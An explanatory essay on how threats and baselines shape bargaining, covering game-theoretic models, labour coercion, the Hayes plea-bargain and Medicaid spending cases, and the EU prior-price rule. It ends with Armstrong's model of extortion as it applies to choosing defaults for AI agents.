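The formula divides the best total of 3 into 2 for P and 1 for Q, because P can choose the top row and finish exactly 1 ahead of Q whatever she does. One would otherwise expect 1.5 each, since each party can guarantee an average of at least 0 by choosing at random with suitable odds.

The formula allows Q's share to fall below zero. If P could threaten Q with a loss of 15 instead of 5, while still losing only 1 himself, he would get 12 and Q would get −2. She would give him all 10 units plus 2 of her own to be left alone. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, shows that Nash's solution with threats can leave people worse off than a Nash equilibrium, where each party does the best it can given what the other does. Without a deal, P would do best to do nothing,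 since he would lose 1 by hurting Q. Q would then get 0, so the bargain leaves her 2 units worse off.

She might refuse to believe him, because he has no reason to spend 1 on hurting her once the talks have failed. Nash's solution assumes that P must carry out whatever he declared. *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game* (Houba and Bolt, 1997) modelled the negotiation as a series of alternating offers, both with and without such commitment. Its results differed from the standard ones unless further assumptions were added. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can make contracts.

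P can also overcome Q's disbelief by hurting her first and offering to stop, as the dictator does. But every month she holds out then adds losses that no agreement can reverse, and P bears some of them. If he loses 1 each month and still gets 7 in the end, after two months he is no better off than he would have been with a peaceful split that gave him 5.

Kohlberg and Neyman extend Nash's solution to larger groups by considering every way of dividing the people into two opposing camps and averaging over the threats each camp could make. They are especially interested in spoilers, such as an official who can refuse a building permit. A spoiler who can reduce everybody's payoff from 1 to 0, including his own, gains nothing from this power against one other person, because he would lose as much as she would. Against two others, he gets 4/3 and they get 5/6 each. As the number of others grows,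 his share approaches a quarter of the group's total payoff.

If the group needs approval from two such officials, together they get 42 per cent. If either official's approval is enough, they get only 8.5 per cent between them, because each can replace the other. Penalising officials who refuse approval for no good reason also reduces their share. If the expected penalty is a fraction *c* of the output lost, an official's share is multiplied by (1 − *c*)², so a penalty worth half the lost output cuts his share by three quarters.

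### School boards and their voters

In Nash's model neither party controls the agenda. In the late 1970s, the political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal studied what happens when one party, which they called the setter, makes all the proposals and the other can only accept or reject them. Their main example was a school board that wants as large a budget as possible and needs a majority of local voters to approve it. If the voters reject the budget, spending goes to a fallback level, which Romer and Rosenthal called the reversion.

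The voter in the middle decides the result. Her ideal budget is 50, and she dislikes a budget above that as much as one the same amount below it. If the fallback is 30, rejecting the proposal leaves her 20 below her ideal, so she will accept anything up to 20 above it, and the board can get a budget of 70. If the fallback is 10, the board can get 90.

| Fallback | Distance from the voter's ideal | Largest budget the board can get |
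|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 | 40 | 90 |
| 30 | 20 | 70 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 70 | 20 | 70 |

When the fallback is below 50, lowering it by one unit raises the board's budget by one unit. With a fallback of 10, for example, the board gets a budget of 90, and the voter gains nothing from the agreement because the two budgets are equally bad for her. A fallback above 50 also suits the board, which can keep that amount by making proposals that the voter rejects. The worst fallback for the board is 50, the voter's ideal.

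A parent may mind a closed school far more than a somewhat higher tax bill. If a shortfall bothers the voter twice as much as an equal excess, a fallback of 30 lets the board obtain 90, rather than the 70 it could obtain if both bothered the voter equally.

A low fallback is dangerous for a board that misjudges its voters. Suppose the fallback is 10 and the board thinks the middle voter's ideal is equally likely to be 50 or 45. If the board asks for 90, it gets 90 half the time and 10 half the time, an average of 50. If it asks for 80, it gets 80 in both cases. A second vote removes much of the risk, because the board can ask for 90 first and come down to 80 if it loses, for an average of 85. This assumes that voters don't reject the first proposal in the hope of a better second one. Romer and Rosenthal likewise concluded that a board unsure of the turnout should plan a series of proposals,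 each lower than the last.

Oregon's school districts worked much like this model. Voters decided the budget in referendums, and a district could hold several in a row for the same year's spending. Until 1987, state rules often left a district with little or no money to run its schools if voters rejected every proposal. From 1987 to 1990, a new "safety net" guaranteed each district at least as many dollars as it had spent the year before.

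In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal used this change to test the theory. If boards had been getting large budgets because voters feared the fallback, raising the fallback should have weakened the boards. The study found that the safety net sharply limited a board's ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

A change in the law is better evidence than a comparison of districts with high and low fallbacks, which may differ in many other ways. But something else may still have affected Oregon's school budgets in the same years. The model also predicts only a limited improvement for voters. If a board had already pushed spending up to 70, the safety net would make 70 the new fallback. The board could not then go to 90, but the voter could get back to 50 only as inflation reduced the value of the guaranteed dollars.

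State rules set the fallback, so the boards had not created their voters' predicament. On Zimmerman's account, such a board, like the rival factory owner on the island, exploits a bad alternative without having prevented a better one. The case would be different if the board had lobbied the state to keep the fallback low, and the model shows why a board might want to do that.

### Employers who pay for force

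School boards in Oregon did not change the fallback, but *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models an employer who spends money to make a worker's fallback worse. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call his means of doing this "guns", a term that also covers guards, confiscated identity papers, courts that favor him and strikebreakers.

The employer chooses an amount of force, *g*, and at the same time offers the worker a contract. It sets her pay and any punishment, both of which may depend on whether the work succeeds. If she rejects the contract, she gets

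her outside option − *g*

because he hurts her by *g* before she gets away. If she accepts, she decides how hard to work. More effort makes success more likely but is unpleasant for her. She has no savings for him to take, so he can motivate her only with wages and punishments, and the contract must be at least as good for her as refusing.

As with the threat that earned P 7 units, an agreement spares Q the loss, but the employer has to pay for his guns whether or not she accepts. In the earlier example, if P had to spend his 1 unit in advance while Q could still avoid losing 5, he would end with 6.5, which is less than 7 but more than 5.

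The model makes no distinction between an employer who threatens to have the worker beaten if she turns him down and one who has already locked away her identity papers and offers to return them if she signs. Both reduce what she gets if she refuses, and nothing else they do affects the terms she accepts.

The central result is that force and effort increase together. Suppose the employer pays a bonus only when the work succeeds. One more unit of force lets him cut the bonus by 1 and increase the punishment for failure by 1. The worker still gains as much from succeeding, so she works just as hard, and the employer saves 1 whenever the work succeeds. Harder work succeeds more often, so force saves him more when the worker puts in more effort. A unit of force saves him 0.5 on average if the work succeeds half the time, and 0.9 if it succeeds nine times in ten. If, for illustration, *g* units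 of force cost him *g*²/20, he will use 5 units in the first case and 9 in the second.

The same example shows why coercion is wasteful. The worker loses one unit for each unit of force, while the employer saves only 0.5 or 0.9 and must also pay for the guns. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that in their model coercion makes people work harder but always reduces the combined welfare of employer and worker.

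The model also predicts that an employer whose workers produce more valuable goods will use more force, because he wants more effort from them. A worker is therefore worse off with a more productive employer, whereas in most models of free labour she would share in his success. Workers with better outside options are harder to motivate, so their employers ask for less effort and use less force. If workers can choose what to learn, they will avoid skills that are useful only to their present employer and concentrate on those that would help them leave.

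Bad alternatives make force more profitable, so employers have a reason to worsen them by other means as well. In *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, Dippel, Greif and Trefler model plantation owners who lobby the government to evict and jail squatters farming small plots, and apply the idea to the sugar colonies of the British West Indies after slavery ended there in 1838. A planter who does this need not threaten any of his workers, because he offers a wage to people whom the police have kept from farming for themselves.

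The historical evidence on labour coercion had long seemed contradictory. In 1970 the economist Evsey Domar argued that slavery and serfdom are more likely where labour is scarce, because free workers would then command high wages. The Caribbean fits his argument, since Europeans brought slaves to islands whose population had collapsed. But many historians attribute the decline of feudalism in western Europe to labour scarcity, because serfs could find better alternatives, especially in towns, after the Black Death and later epidemics. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson had also found that European colonists were more likely to set up coercive institutions where the population was dense.

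In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, labour scarcity raises the price of what workers produce, which makes their effort more valuable and encourages coercion. It also improves workers' outside options, which discourages coercion. Scarcity increases coercion only if its direct effect on prices is larger than its direct effect on outside options. This could explain why population decline in eastern Europe coincided with a return to serfdom, a fact that the historian Robert Brenner had used against the usual explanation of feudal decline. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think the loss of population there probably raised crop prices more than it improved peasants' outside options.

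That explanation is plausible, but a model in which scarcity can either increase or reduce coercion will fit almost any history unless someone measures prices and outside options separately. A study of nineteenth-century Britain by Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman comes closer to a test. Under the Master and Servant Acts, employers could have workers prosecuted for breaking their contracts. Naidu and Yuchtman examined what happened when demand for labour changed, and their results fit the prediction that higher demand increases coercion.

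The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman found that slaves in the American South often received an income close to that of comparable free workers, and the International Labour Organization has reported something similar about forced labourers today. Such incomes need not mean that coercion does little harm. In the model, a coerced worker may be paid a good deal because she works very hard, and still be much worse off than if she could have refused. Fogel and Engerman also thought that gang labour in the fields was productive, so they were puzzled that it disappeared from the South after emancipation. In the model, gang labour may have been productive only because workers could not refuse it. This would explain why it ended once they were free.

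### Bargaining that rewards threats less

Nash's solution with threats gives people a reason to find new ways of hurting one another. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* (Diffractor, 2022) gives the example of someone who acquires an option that he doesn't care about but that the other party would pay $1,000 to avoid. Under Nash's solution, he can demand $500 for not using it, and he never has to use it. If he finds an option that is twice as bad for the other party, he can demand twice as much.

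Diffractor traces the problem to the assumption that a party can never lose by having more options. This assumption fails in the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If P's car has no steering wheel, through no fault of his own, a sensible opponent swerves. If his car does have one, she can reasonably demand that he swerve some of the time. Similarly, Q might pay a great deal to someone who was bound to hurt her unless she paid, but that doesn't mean she should pay someone who could easily leave her alone.

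As one remedy, Diffractor suggested allowing only equilibria as fallbacks, so that each party's fallback action is its best response to the other's. P's threat to give up 1 unit to make Q lose 5 would then no longer count, because P would rather do nothing. The two would split the 10 units equally.

But a bargaining situation may have many equilibria, and the suggestion leaves open which one to use. If P lost nothing by hurting Q, hurting her and leaving her alone would both be best responses for him, and he would still get 7.5 with the first as the fallback. A reader also objected that the suggestion gives people an incentive to change their preferences before they bargain. If P learned to enjoy hurting Q, so that he gained 1 by it, his threat would qualify as a fallback and he would get 8.

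Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value, avoids having to choose among equilibria. It is easiest to understand when P can choose among several actions and Q can only pay him. Suppose P owns the land next to Q's farm and is deciding what to build.

| What P builds | P's payoff | Q's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Reservoir | 4 | 8 | 12 |
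| Waste dump | 5 | −20 | −15 |

Left to himself, P would build the factory and get 6. The reservoir is best for the two of them together, so Q offers to pay him 2 to build it instead, plus a cent so that he comes out ahead. Each of them ends with about 6. The dump doesn't affect this deal, because P would not build it for its own sake. On Nash's solution with threats, P would get 9 and Q 3 if he could build only the factory or the reservoir. If he could also threaten to build the dump, he would get 18.5 and she would get −6.5.

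For situations like this one, where Q can only pay, Diffractor proved that no other result satisfies five conditions. First, each party gets at least what it could secure alone. Second, the two leave no joint gain unclaimed. Third, adding a duplicate of an existing option doesn't change the result. Fourth, P never loses by gaining an option. Fifth, the result stays the same if P becomes able to destroy Q's payoff without reducing his own payoff, in addition to whatever else he does.

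When both parties can act, the ROSE value imagines that chance decides which of them moves first, and averages the two cases. The first mover picks an action, and the other then either looks after herself or accepts a payment to do what is best for both. The most P can extract with a given action is therefore

the largest total possible after that action − the most Q could get for herself after it

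If *s* is again the largest possible total, P gets half of *s* plus half the difference between the most he can extract and the most Q can extract.

Both parts of the subtraction assume that P has already taken the action. If the action lowers Q's payoff by 5 whatever she does next, the total and the most she could get for herself both fall by 5, so P can extract no more than before. In effect, the ROSE value treats such damage as permanent even if an agreement could have prevented it. Permanent damage doesn't improve P's terms under Nash's solution either.

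The protection is weaker when the damage depends on how Q responds. Suppose 10 units are at stake and each party could extract 5, so they split them equally. P then arranges matters so that Q suffers badly unless she settles for 2. Her best response is to take the 2, so P can now extract 8, and his ROSE value rises from 5 to 5 + (8 − 5)/2 = 6.5. His gain is the same whether she would lose 5 or 5,000 by defying him, so he profits from the threat but has no reason to make it more severe than necessary. Diffractor therefore called the ROSE value resistant to threats, not immune to them, and later reported an unfinished alternative that closes this gap.

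The ROSE value also guarantees that small changes in what people want have only small effects on the result, and that everyone gets at least what they could be sure of without an agreement, even in groups of more than two. It assumes that the parties can pay each other and know each other's payoffs. If they can't pay each other, there may be several solutions, and they would have to bargain over which to use.

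Q must also be willing to refuse demands for more than the solution gives P. She can refuse only some of the time to avoid losing every deal. If P's proper share is 5 and he demands 7, Q can accept with a probability slightly below 5/7. If a refusal leaves P with nothing, he then averages just under 5 and would have done better to ask for his proper share. But Q loses the deal more than a quarter of the time, and a P who doesn't know her policy may keep demanding 7.

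People who sell useful things may find the result unfair. One reader imagined a baker with a loaf that he will throw away if Q doesn't buy it. The loaf is worth nothing to him, so under the ROSE value she should pay him a cent, although the ingredients cost him a dollar. The man who bought up all the penicillin would also get a cent, if he has no use for it himself and Q is the only customer left. That would remove his reason for cornering the market, but also a manufacturer's reason for making penicillin. The baker can protect himself by agreeing on a price with Q before he buys the flour. That would be harder for a manufacturer, because his customers don't yet know they will fall ill.

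## How law fixes the baseline

Courts and legislatures often have to choose a baseline that one party can change beforehand. A prosecutor decides which charges a defendant faces before bargaining over them, a national government decides how much money its states come to depend on, and a shop sets the price it later advertises a discount from. American and European law treats these situations quite differently.

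### Plea bargaining and the heavier charge

In a plea bargain, a defendant gives up the right to a trial, usually in return for a lighter charge or sentence. In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide how hard a prosecutor may press for one. A Kentucky grand jury had charged Paul Lewis Hayes with passing a forged cheque for $88.30, a crime that carried 2 to 10 years in prison. The prosecutor said he would recommend five years if Hayes pleaded guilty. If Hayes insisted on a trial, the prosecutor would go back to the grand jury and have him charged as a habitual criminal, which meant a mandatory life sentence for a third felony. Hayes had two earlier convictions, one at 17 that sent him to a reformatory and another that led only to probation. He refused to plead guilty, the prosecutor did as he had said, and Hayes was sentenced to life in prison.

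Suppose, for illustration, that Hayes had an 80 per cent chance of being convicted and would have got six years for the cheque alone. A trial would then have meant an average of 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 years in prison, slightly less than the five years on offer. If life meant 15 years before parole, the heavier charge would have raised his expected sentence at trial to 0.8 × 15 = 12 years. The plea now looked seven years better than a trial, although the prosecutor was still offering the same five years.

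Five of the nine justices ruled against Hayes. Justice Potter Stewart wrote for them that the case was in practice the same as if the grand jury had charged Hayes as a habitual criminal from the start and the prosecutor had offered to drop that charge. Everyone agreed that the evidence supported the habitual-criminal charge. The majority's baseline is therefore the heaviest charge the prosecutor could lawfully have brought, whether or not he had brought it. If Hayes refused the plea deal, he faced prosecution for what he had done, and he had no right to anything better. Wertheimer's account of coercion treats plea bargains the same way.

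Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by two others, took the charge that the prosecutor first chose as the baseline. He thought it better to hold the prosecution to "the charge it was originally content to bring". The appeals court that ruled for Hayes had reasoned that a prosecutor who brings a lesser charge has already decided that the public interest doesn't require a greater one. Justice Lewis Powell, who dissented separately, asked whether the prosecutor might reasonably have brought the heavier charge in the first place. He inferred that this prosecutor himself had thought a life sentence unreasonable for an $88 cheque.

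These baselines give different results when the prosecutor changes the order of events.

| Baseline | Prosecutor threatens to add the heavier charge | Prosecutor brings the heavier charge first, then offers to drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority: heaviest lawful charge | Offer | Offer |
| Blackmun: charge first brought | Threat | Offer in practice, because courts defer to the first charge |
| Powell: charge that the public interest justifies | Threat | Threat if the prosecutor overcharged to get a plea, but courts can rarely prove it |

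Blackmun saw that an aggressive prosecutor could get round his rule by bringing the greater charge in every case and only then starting to bargain. This might leave the defendant worse off, because he would probably face higher bail and a judge less willing to accept the bargain. Stewart similarly defended his own rule by arguing that if prosecutors could not openly threaten a greater charge, they would bargain in secret.

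Blackmun still preferred that the prosecutor bring the charge at the beginning, for reasons that apply to other kinds of baseline manipulation. A prosecutor who must choose the charge first doesn't yet know whether this defendant will plead, so he sets it with an average defendant in mind. An innocent person who wants a trial is then less likely to face a penalty designed to break his resistance. The public can also see the charge and judge whether the policy is fair. A defendant who hears only a warning can't tell whether a grand jury would approve the heavier charge, and there was no sign that Hayes was offered the five-year deal again after the grand jury approved his.

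Powell would have condemned both practices in principle. He conceded that courts can seldom find out why a prosecutor chose a first charge. Zimmerman's two prosecutors present the same difficulty, because they bring the same heavy charge for different reasons. In Hayes's case, however, the prosecutor had admitted his purpose. Powell's baseline is therefore the hardest of the three to manipulate in theory, but in practice it works mainly against prosecutors who admit their purpose.

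The legislature can change the majority's baseline, though the prosecutor's timing cannot. When legislators authorise more severe penalties, a defendant has a right to expect less, and any given plea offer appears more generous. Kentucky later narrowed its habitual criminal law. Under the new version, Hayes would have faced at most 10 to 20 years, and at least one of his earlier convictions would not have counted. The same conversation with the same prosecutor would have had a different baseline. Hale's objection to equating what people owe one another with what the law says they owe is especially awkward here, because the state both writes the penalties and bargains over them.

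The majority also had to explain two earlier decisions. The Court had held that a judge may not vindictively give someone a longer sentence for successfully appealing, and that a prosecutor may not turn a minor charge into a serious one because the defendant appealed. Stewart said that in those cases the state had imposed a penalty unilaterally, whereas plea bargaining involves no punishment as long as the accused is "free to accept or reject" the offer. This reverses the usual view of coercion, because it treats a harm as more acceptable when it is conditional. A highwayman's victim is also free to reject his proposal, so Stewart's distinction works only if the prosecutor was already entitled to bring the heavier charge. His argument therefore depends mostly on his choice of baseline. Blackmun saw little difference between punishing someone for appealing and punishing him for wanting a trial.

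### Conditions on public money

Congress can pay the states to do many things that the American constitution doesn't let it order them to do. In 1984 it told the Secretary of Transportation to withhold part of the federal highway money from any state where people under 21 could legally buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). It accepted that a financial inducement might be so coercive that pressure turned into compulsion, but found that this one wasn't, because South Dakota stood to lose only 5 per cent of the funds it could otherwise get under certain highway programmes.

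For 25 years this limit had no practical effect. Baker (2013) notes that the Court had never struck down an offer of federal money to the states as coercive. It first did so in 2012, in a case about Medicaid, the programme through which the federal government and the states pay for poor people's medical care. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required states to extend Medicaid to nearly all adults under 65 with incomes up to 133 per cent of the federal poverty line. The federal government would pay the full cost of covering the new patients at first and 90 per cent later. A state that refused could lose all its Medicaid money, including what it already received for children, disabled people and others.

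Seven of the nine justices found this threat unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts called it "a gun to the head" in his opinion (*National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*, edited version, Teaching American History).

| | Drinking age (1987) | Medicaid (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| What the state had to do | Raise its drinking age to 21 | Cover more poor adults |
| What it could lose by refusing | 5% of its federal highway funds | All its federal Medicaid funds |
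| Share of the state's budget | Less than 0.5% | More than 10% |

The federal government expected to spend about $3.3 trillion on the existing Medicaid programme between 2010 and 2019. Roberts left the expansion in place. Congress could still offer money for the new patients and refuse it to states that wouldn't cover them, but it could no longer take away those states' existing Medicaid funds.

Suppose a state values its existing grant at 100, the new money at 20, and the expansion's spending and unwelcome policy at −30. Under the Act as Congress wrote it, the state would end up with 100 + 20 − 30 = 90 if it accepted the expansion and 0 if it refused. After the ruling, it would keep 100 if it refused, and so be better off refusing. Roberts treated the existing grant as part of the state's baseline and the new money as an addition to it, so withdrawing the grant would make the state worse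 off, while withholding the new money would not.

Yet no state had a right to the 100. Since 1965 the Medicaid statute had reserved Congress's right to "alter, amend, or repeal" any part of the programme. If the baseline is what Congress owed the states, they had no complaint about losing all their Medicaid funding, and the whole proposal was an offer. Roberts's baseline resembles the predictive one, because it depends on money that states had received for decades and had built their health services around.

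In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*, Ginsburg (2012) rejected that baseline in an opinion that one other justice joined on this point. In her view there were not two grants to compare, because the Act merely enlarged a programme that Congress had amended more than 50 times and had already extended to millions of pregnant women and children. Forecasters expected the Act to raise the states' own Medicaid spending by only 0.8 per cent. She added that Congress could have repealed Medicaid and then enacted "Medicaid II", a single programme for both old and new patients. States that declined to join would have received nothing, and on Roberts's reasoning they would have lost nothing by refusing. She asked what right a court had to stop Congress from expanding Medicaid without first repealing it.

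Ginsburg's Medicaid II is the free supplier's manoeuvre, in which a firm ends a service and later restores it on new terms. Roberts replied that repeal "would certainly not be that easy", because practical constraints would inhibit or even prevent it (quoted in Remapping Debate's *Does Congress have to tear down before it can build up?*). That is a reasonable answer if repeal means leaving millions of patients without cover and facing their anger at the next election. It is weaker if a single bill ends the old programme one day and starts the new one the next. Nobody would lose cover, and the states would face the same choice as before. A judge who wanted to stop this would have to treat the two programmes as one, as Ginsburg said they were.

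Roberts and Ginsburg also disagreed about how much warning the states had. Roberts thought a state that joined Medicaid in its early years could hardly have foreseen such a dramatic change. Ginsburg replied that the terms had to be clear when a state took the money, not when the programme began, and that the new rules would not apply until 2014. Blumstein, who filed a brief supporting the states, reads the decision as limiting substantial, unforeseeable changes to major existing programmes. If he is right, Congress could protect itself by giving more specific warnings whenever it sets up a grant. States would probably accept them, since the benefits begin at once and Congress may never impose the conditions.

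Congress could also threaten less at a time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), Roberts declined to say where the line falls below 10 per cent of a state's budget, and few other federal programmes come close to Medicaid in size. Five separate laws that each put 2 per cent of the budget at risk might survive where one law that risked 10 per cent would not. Medicaid also became a source of leverage over time, as annual federal spending on it rose from $631.6 million in 1966 to $269.5 billion in 2010. The states' dependence on this money made the later threat so powerful, whether or not Congress had planned to use it that way.

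### Whether any baseline explains the spending cases

Comparing the two spending cases makes a single baseline hard to defend. Both laws were threats if the baseline is the money a state would otherwise have received, because South Dakota also stood to lose funds it was used to getting, but both were offers if the baseline is what Congress owes the states. The gap between half of one per cent and ten per cent is a difference in pressure, and it decides the cases only if coercion has a threshold like Zimmerman's *n*.

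Bagenstos (2014) reads the Medicaid ruling narrowly, as finding coercion only when Congress tells states that to stay in a very large existing programme they must also join an entirely separate one. That reading fits both decisions, but it describes where the Court drew the line more than it explains why. *In Defence of the ACA's Medicaid Expansion* (2013) goes further and argues that the expansion would have passed Roberts's own test, properly applied.

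The four conservative justices who wrote a joint opinion seem to have used a different baseline. *Coercion, the ACA Spending Clause Opinions, and the Future of Cooperative Federalism* suggests that they thought a state had some legitimate claim to the money its citizens pay in federal taxes. On this view, a state that refused the grant would fall below its baseline, because its citizens would still pay for other states' programmes and get nothing back. The article objects that anyone who turns down a subsidy must pay the full cost himself, which makes the subsidy tempting but not coercive. The joint opinion's baseline would also cover new grants, since a state's citizens help to pay for those too, so almost any large conditional grant could look like a threat.

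Berman (2012), in *Coercion, Compulsion, and the ACA*, tried to analyze coercion without relying on what the states were entitled to. Writing nearly three months before the ruling, he distinguished coercion, which is wrongful pressure, from compulsion, which is having no realistic choice. A law student with heavy debts and a single job offer may be compelled to work for clients she dislikes, but nobody coerces her. A man who hands a briefcase containing his family's savings to a thug who threatens moderate violence is coerced but perhaps not compelled, since he should have run. Berman thought that states had no realistic choice about Medicaid, but that this didn't matter, because even a teacher can legitimately leave a student with no realistic choice.

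Berman argued that whether the threat was coercive depended on Congress's reason for withholding the money. Suppose a state is willing to pay its share of treating disabled people but refuses to pay for a separate group of adults. Berman saw no legitimate reason for the federal government to stop contributing to the disabled people's care, so he concluded that it could only be penalising the state for exercising its constitutional right to refuse. He therefore considered the threat coercive even though the government owed the state none of the money.

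Berman had called an earlier article "Coercion Without Baselines", but his test still has a baseline. It forbids the government to treat someone who has a right "less well than it otherwise would" in order to punish or discourage the use of that right. To apply it, a court must work out what a state would have received if Congress had not been trying to influence that state. The repeal manoeuvre does not get around this no-penalty baseline, since repealing Medicaid in order to offer it back to the states with conditions would have the same improper purpose. But legislators can give a better reason, for example that a single programme with uniform rules is cheaper to run, and a court would then have to decide whether they meant it.

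Others doubt that the idea of coercion helps here. Greve (2014) says he cannot think of a coherent theory of duress grounded in the constitution, and adds that not every state regarded the expansion as a threat. Some states that had sued to stop it later sought the money. Wright (2022), in *How to Do Away with Coercion in the Law*, wants courts to drop the word. He argues that states have no will that pressure could overcome, and that judges would do better to ask directly what federalism is worth, including how much they value national unity and local experiment. But a judge who follows his advice must still decide whether Congress may withdraw an old grant to enforce a new policy, and that is hard to do without deciding whether a state may count on the old grant.

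### The lowest price of the last 30 days

European consumer law fixes the baseline more mechanically, through a rule on misleading prices. The rule does not deal with coercion, since a shopper who is told that an ordinary price is a bargain has not been threatened and can freely walk away. It is relevant here because it is meant to stop a seller from moving the point of comparison just before using it.

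A shop selling bananas at €1.29 could raise the price to €1.69 for a day and then advertise a reduction to €1.29. To prevent this, an EU directive defines the "prior price" as the lowest one the trader applied during a look-back period of at least 30 days before the reduction (quoted in *Price reductions under CJEU scrutiny*, In Principle).

A case against the German discounter Aldi Süd clarified what the rule requires. In a weekly leaflet, Aldi Süd advertised bananas at €1.29, marked down from a last selling price of €1.69, an advertised cut of 23 per cent according to Euronews (2024). The leaflet also stated, correctly, that the lowest price of the last 30 days had been €1.29, so measured from that price there was no reduction. A consumer association sued, and a German court asked the EU's highest court whether printing the 30-day low was enough. In September 2024 the court ruled that the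 trader must calculate the percentage from that price, according to its press release (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024). A slogan that stresses how good a price is, such as "price highlight", must also be based on the 30-day low.

Aldi had disclosed the facts, but the judges held that this did not excuse a comparison with the wrong price. In Hayes's case, however, the American majority counted it in the prosecutor's favor that he had stated his terms at the outset. Disclosure matters more when the worry is that an official will take revenge without warning than when it is that the headline figure will mislead people.

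Using the lowest price is stricter than using the average. If a shop charges €1.69 for bananas on 29 days and €1.29 on one, its average price is about €1.68, so under an average-price rule it could advertise a large reduction to €1.29 every month. The EU rule prevents this because the single day at €1.29 sets the baseline. But an honest shop that normally charges €1.69 and sells bananas at €0.99 for one day must wait a month before it can advertise €1.29 as a reduction.

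A seller can still move the baseline by keeping the price high for long enough. Suppose a shop earns €90 a day from bananas at the lower price and €70 at the higher one, because it loses customers. Without the rule, it could charge the higher price for one day, lose €20, and then run a misleading advertisement. The rule makes it keep the higher price for 30 days first, which raises the loss to €600. A longer required period would raise the loss further.

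A seller can also compare its price with another figure, such as a recommended retail price. In another leaflet, Aldi Süd advertised an energy drink at €0.99 as 23 per cent off a recommended retail price of €1.29. According to Particle.news' *Court Bars Aldi Süd's UVP Percent-Off Ads Citing 30-Day Price Rule*, an appeal court in Düsseldorf found this misleading because the discount was not based on the lowest price of the previous 30 days, though it allowed a further appeal.

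### Look-back periods and coercion

One could define a threat in a similar way. The lowest recent price is the best deal a shopper could have had, so the baseline would be the best position Q held during a fixed period before the proposal. A court would not need to know what P intended or what would have happened without him. If the period is one year, the dictator who takes his subjects' rights in January and sells them back in June is making threats. So is the free supplier, which makes its demand a month after closing its program. The supplier could wait a year, but at 25 a month it would lose 300 in fees from each customer, and new rivals would have a year to appear. Congress could not avoid this rule by repealing Medicaid one month and re-enacting it the next.

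Like the usual baseline, this rule would treat an ordinary shopkeeper's price rise as a threat, and would do so for a whole year. EU law avoids this because it applies only when shops advertise a reduction and leaves them free to raise their prices. It is hard to find an equally convenient limit for a rule about coercion.

A look-back period has a different weakness in plea bargaining. Any period long enough to matter would reach back to before the defendant was charged, so even the mildest plea offer would count as a threat. The period could start with the first charge, but that is close to Blackmun's rule, and prosecutors could get round it by making that charge more severe. A look-back period works best when Q was entitled to keep her earlier position, or at least had done nothing to forfeit it.

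In one area of the law on coercion, courts already look back at earlier conduct, though the victim's rather than P's. An American defendant who says that threats forced him to commit a crime must show that he had no reasonable opportunity to avoid the danger. Wright complains that judges leave the period "utterly unspecified". In one case he discusses, a man owed a gang money for drugs, and its leader allegedly told him that several of his relatives would die unless he robbed banks. The man may have had no reasonable way to avoid the danger if the court looks back only one day, but he had one if it looks back to the day he first bought drugs on credit.

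## Defaults and baselines in the design of AI agents

A court can choose a baseline after hearing what happened, but the designer of an AI agent has to choose one beforehand, and the agent then applies it to situations that nobody has described to it. Designers usually call this baseline a default. They need one default to determine which demands the agent should resist when it bargains, and another to measure the damage it does while carrying out a task.

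### Armstrong's model of extortion

An agent that bargains on someone's behalf should be hard to extort but willing to trade, so its designer needs a way to tell the two apart. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, modelled extortion as a game with up to three moves:

1. P leaves Q alone, which produces the default outcome, or makes a threat.
2. If P makes a threat, Q surrenders or resists.
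3. If Q resists, P carries out the threat or drops it.

The game is extortion if four conditions hold: (1) P prefers Q's surrender to every other outcome; (2) Q prefers the default to surrendering; (3) carrying out the threat is worse for P than dropping it or never making it; and (4) carrying out the threat leaves Q worse off than the default. An ordinary highwayman example with invented payoffs meets all four conditions.

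| Outcome | P's payoff | Q's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Default: P leaves Q alone | 0 | 100 |
| Q surrenders | 10 | 90 |
| Q resists and P carries out the threat | −5 | 0 |
| Q resists and P drops the threat | 0 | 100 |

The last condition excludes ordinary haggling. A carpet seller who says he will walk away unless the buyer pays more is making a kind of threat, but if he leaves, she is without his carpet, which was the default anyway. None of the conditions is about fairness. Armstrong noted that many boycotts in the civil rights movement could count as extortion, depending on the default, although the boycotters were demanding fair treatment.

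He thought that extortion is hard to identify in practice because people disagree about the default. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles. For the Soviets, the default was that any country may station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Once the American blockade was in place and Soviet ships were approaching it, the default seemed to be nuclear war. Hardly any demand could then count as extortion, because almost nothing is worse than nuclear war.

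Negotiators often try to move the default in their favour. When a company wants to cut pay, the union can say that the default is the decent wages the company has always paid. The managers can answer that the default is a profitable company, which in a declining industry means lower wages. If the two sides agree on most of a settlement, it is unclear whether that partial deal becomes the default for the rest of the talks.

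Another negotiator says that he personally has no quarrel with Q, but that he may not be able to control his army when it arrives. He presents himself as offering to prevent a disaster. The second highwayman, who announces a killing before he asks for money, does the same with a disaster he would cause himself.

Armstrong's last example is a photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells the pictures to them at a high price, which is plainly blackmail. But the couple may just have been in the background of another picture, which the photographer is charging them to leave unpublished. Or he may like to work in places where such couples meet. He might not do so deliberately. If photographers who work elsewhere can't make a living, only those who work in such places will be left. The couple then face the same pressure, though nobody has planned to exploit them.

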